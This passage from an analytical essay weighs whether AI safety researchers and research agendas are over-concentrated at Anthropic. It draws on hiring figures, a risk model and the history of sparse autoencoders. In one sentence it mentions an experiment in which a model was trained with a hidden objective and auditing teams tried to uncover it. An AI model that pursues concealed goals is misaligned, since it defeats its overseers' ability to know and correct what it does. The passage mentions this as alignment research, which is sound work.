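| Safety staff at four AI companies (Glass.ai, 2026) | 119 | 373 | 32% |
| Safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent | no figure | no figure | 55% |

The 55% could still be right on its own terms. Suppose that all 119 people Glass.ai counts at Anthropic belong to effective altruism, as do 200 of the 564 researchers McAleese counts elsewhere. Anthropic's share would be 55% if the average person there counted for twice as much as the average person outside. If all 564 belonged, the average person at Anthropic would have to count for nearly six times as much.

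On McAleese's figures, employment in technical AI safety is far less concentrated than funding. The Herfindahl index for the 67 employers is about 320, equivalent to 31 employers of equal size, while the 2026 grants come from the equivalent of three equal funders. Counting 119 people at Anthropic would raise the employment index to only about 520. The field also passes a version of the replacement test. McAleese found that the number of technical researchers was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the other organisations would add nearly 120 jobs in a year, enough for all 119 people if they hired nobody else, though few could offer as much computing power.

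Anthropic's importance depends mostly on who its researchers are. Someone who hires for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, named 30 people at Anthropic with years of earlier experience in technical safety, and expected about two of the names to be wrong. Twenty-one of them had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or nonprofits. Someone in the same discussion replied that Anthropic had done massive damage to the supply of technical researchers for everyone else.

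Some of those researchers might have left their old employers anyway. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it put new products ahead of safety, and now leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, another senior OpenAI researcher, has since joined that team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI in the two years to July 2026, and two of those it names went to nonprofits. It also reports that OpenAI dissolved a second safety team in February 2026 and moved its six members to research and product groups. If Anthropic hadn't existed, OpenAI would probably have kept some of these people and lost others to nonprofits, so only part of its loss is crowding out.

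### Xu's case for Google DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu says he thinks too many safety researchers choose Anthropic over Google DeepMind. Xu writes that Google DeepMind might build the most capable models, because it has many talented people and owns a lot of computing power, so it needs a strong safety team. Anthropic rents its computers, and a supplier such as Amazon could stop renting to it if the supplier started a competitor. Xu also thinks Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, which may attract more of them than would be best for the field. Xu had heard second-hand that many join Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind.

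The first of these reasons would favour Anthropic if it built the most capable models. The point about pleasant workplaces holds whichever company is ahead, and asking recent recruits where else they had applied would be an easy way to check it. Some of the replies that agreed with Xu came from safety researchers at Google DeepMind, who were trying to recruit readers.

Safety researchers may also be part of a wider movement of staff. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that newer companies have had a disproportionate share of the growth in research and engineering jobs. One former DeepMind engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". If that is why safety researchers avoid DeepMind, telling them they would be more useful there may not persuade many of them.

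Xu thought choosing between two AI companies mattered less than choosing between an AI company and an independent group. Xu worried that after a serious accident, the public might see anyone who had worked for an AI company as compromised, much as some climate campaigners see oil company staff who tried to cut emissions. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all moved from AI companies to senior jobs in government or nonprofits. Xu answered that the worry was about how people would see such careers in future.

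### What Carlsmith accepted

The fullest list of objections to the concentration at Anthropic comes from someone who went there anyway. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, names five dangers:

- Researchers at one company may come to think alike.
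- They may become less willing to criticise Anthropic.
- The field may attach unhealthy status to working there.
- Some of them would be more useful elsewhere.
- The field becomes too exposed to a failure at a single organisation.

Carlsmith thought his particular job would be more useful at Anthropic than elsewhere. He also saw some benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus, but said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on the rest.

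His own case is some evidence against the second danger. When he joined, he wrote that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The company agreed to let him write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, and asked to approve only what he wrote about his work there. But he still expected informal pressure, and recognised that owning company shares could distort his judgement. He also had an established reputation as a writer, so a junior researcher may not get the same terms.

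Other prominent critics spoke out as they left. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction and attracted enormous attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, had quit that February, writing that it was hard to let values govern actions under constant pressure. Their departures show that Anthropic's researchers can criticise it, though speaking out is easiest for those who have already decided to leave. The departures don't show how many of the researchers who stayed agree with Coxon and Sharma.

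The danger of a single failure depends partly on whether Anthropic stays as careful as its researchers expect. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that OpenAI's problems are deeper. But he also found that much of Anthropic's staff didn't share that culture and assumed they would muddle through. If that attitude spread, it would affect a large share of the field's most experienced people at once.

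Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. He points out that this thought experiment can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. They might have kept OpenAI's safety teams going or founded nonprofits, or some might have spent the years making AI more capable.

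### One excellent team or several adequate ones

Defenders of the concentration expect strong researchers to achieve more together, because they learn from one another and give better feedback. One of Xu's critics also guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power than Google DeepMind does, and thought a smaller, less bureaucratic company would be easier to influence. Carlsmith wanted to see first-hand how a leading company builds AI, and to work with the people most likely to put good safety methods into practice.

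Evidence from other sciences only partly supports the argument about colleagues, since the most productive groups seem to be far smaller than Anthropic's safety staff. The argument about computing power and unreleased models is stronger, because a small nonprofit can't easily obtain either.

One reply to Xu suggested that the answer depends on whether safety at an AI company is an "O-ring process" or a "swiss-cheese process". In an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one faulty part makes the whole system fail. In a Swiss-cheese process, each layer of protection has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up, so every extra layer helps.

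Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if they employ no safety researchers, and that 100 researchers can work at either. The table gives the chance that neither company causes a disaster, under three assumptions. In the first column of results, each researcher removes 2% of their company's remaining risk. The second column is the same except that researchers at B achieve only a quarter as much, because its managers rarely listen to them. In the third, a company's risk stays at 20% until it has 80 researchers, then falls to 2%.

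| Researchers at A and B | Every researcher helps | B's managers rarely listen | A company needs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

If every researcher helps, an even split is best, and Xu is right. But if a company needs nearly all the researchers to become safer, an even split leaves both companies as dangerous as before. The middle column of results is closest to the actual disagreement. One person who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence both companies thought Google DeepMind was too large and complicated to change. This person didn't think Anthropic's culture was good enough yet either, but believed it could become "the one actually good scaling lab", meaning a company that builds the largest AI models safely. On that view, moving researchers to Google DeepMind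 would achieve almost nothing, even though its models might be just as dangerous.

The table assumes that safety research helps only the company that pays for it. If the greatest need is for new methods that any company can copy, researchers should work wherever they are most productive, and each company needs only enough of them to apply what the others discover. This arrangement requires the companies to publish their research. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have described difficulty in getting resources or permission to publish.

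Finke also used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. These results are a poor guide to how researchers spend their time or which company does more for safety, because Finke missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and AI companies keep most of their work on making models more capable secret.

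Some critics want safety researchers to leave AI companies. One of Finke's readers argued that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams, because the teams can't prevent extinction and campaigners could more easily get the companies shut down if they had none. One of Carlsmith's readers wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith agrees that governments should restrain AI development, but thinks that somebody must use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. He also expects that researchers inside a company can help with restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

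Anthropic began when researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safer company. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' joke, presents the same move as a radical idea that nobody has tried. Repeating it would give safety researchers one more employer, but it would also add a competitor to the AI race that many of them want to slow down.

### Sparse autoencoders

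Anthropic may also influence researchers who never work there. *Agenda narrowing* occurs when a field's questions or methods shift towards those the dominant organisation prefers. The best place to look for it is *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic has been a leader in this work, and from 2023 it promoted a method called the *sparse autoencoder*.

The method deals with the fact that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the model's activity as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. If x is the activity of one layer, the autoencoder calculates

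f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the list of features and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises active features. Raising λ gives fewer active features, which are usually easier to understand, but a less accurate reconstruction.

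In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features, many with a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

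Interpretability was already popular with newcomers by then. It featured in 52% of fellows' presentations in one cohort of the training programme MATS, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. McAleese lists nine interpretability groups outside Anthropic that began between 2022 and 2024, six of them in 2024. By 2025 the nine groups had 82 staff, twice McAleese's figure for all of Anthropic's safety researchers.

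### Imitation or a reasonable response

A striking result gives everyone a reason to look more closely, so a rush of work after one doesn't prove that people are copying a famous company. Cunningham and colleagues, working without Anthropic's help, published similar findings in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* a few weeks before Anthropic's 2023 paper. By the following spring Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's paper on its commercial model, so in this case the company took in an outsider who had been working on the same problem.

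Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the company's method against simpler alternatives and moved away from it while the company continued, which would not be expected of outsiders who were merely imitating the company. The team had invested heavily in the method, and in 2024 it released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They found that a simple linear classifier trained directly on the model's activity detected harmful intent in users' requests better than one that used the autoencoder's features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team made further work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, had reached a similar conclusion after comparing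 the method with simpler ones on more than 100 datasets.

Sparse autoencoders can still be useful despite these results, because they may reveal something nobody suspected, while a classifier can find only what it was trained to find. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also had other evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

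Anthropic changed direction about twenty months after Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team would concentrate less on explaining models completely and more on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. This order suggests that Anthropic didn't decide when everyone else should abandon an approach. The episode also supports Xu, because one of the most thorough checks came from a safety team at another large AI company, which had the staff and computing power to take the method seriously before rejecting it.

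The field's other work also kept growing. Of the 25 groups in McAleese's list that started in 2023 or 2024, only seven specialise in interpretability. Those seven have 65 staff, compared with 100 at the three new groups that mainly test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some of the seven also use quite different methods. Timaeus, for example, studies how a model's structure develops during training. McAleese gives each organisation a single category, so the list doesn't record how many people switched topics within an organisation. But these numbers suggest that the field didn't simply follow Anthropic.

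Interpretability research may still have narrowed. A promising early result can draw people away from unexplored options, as in the streetlight experiment, even if each of them chooses sensibly. Measuring this would require comparing the number of interpretability projects that didn't use sparse autoencoders before October 2023 with the number afterwards. The 52% of MATS presentations can't be used to measure it, because that figure covers all of interpretability in a single cohort, and fellows' topics depend partly on which mentors are available.

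Free tools and training programmes made it easier for outsiders to use Anthropic's ideas and to find their own. Decode Research, one of the nine interpretability groups, runs a website where anyone can browse the features that sparse autoencoders have found. In 2025 participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with Decode to release open tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic has since added a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists it among programmes open to people outside the usual hiring routes.

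MATS gives newcomers a wider choice of mentors, including staff of Anthropic, its competitors, government institutes and independent groups. It has trained 446 fellows, and about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Timaeus and Apollo Research, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Only the start-ups that their founders wouldn't have started without MATS count as crowding in, and Anthropic can claim only part of the credit for the programme because so many other organisations contribute to it.

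Anthropic's new priorities will be another test of its influence. Outside groups that switch to translating models' activity into text after comparing it with simpler methods will have responded to evidence. Those that switch without making the comparison may just be following Anthropic or hoping it will hire their staff.
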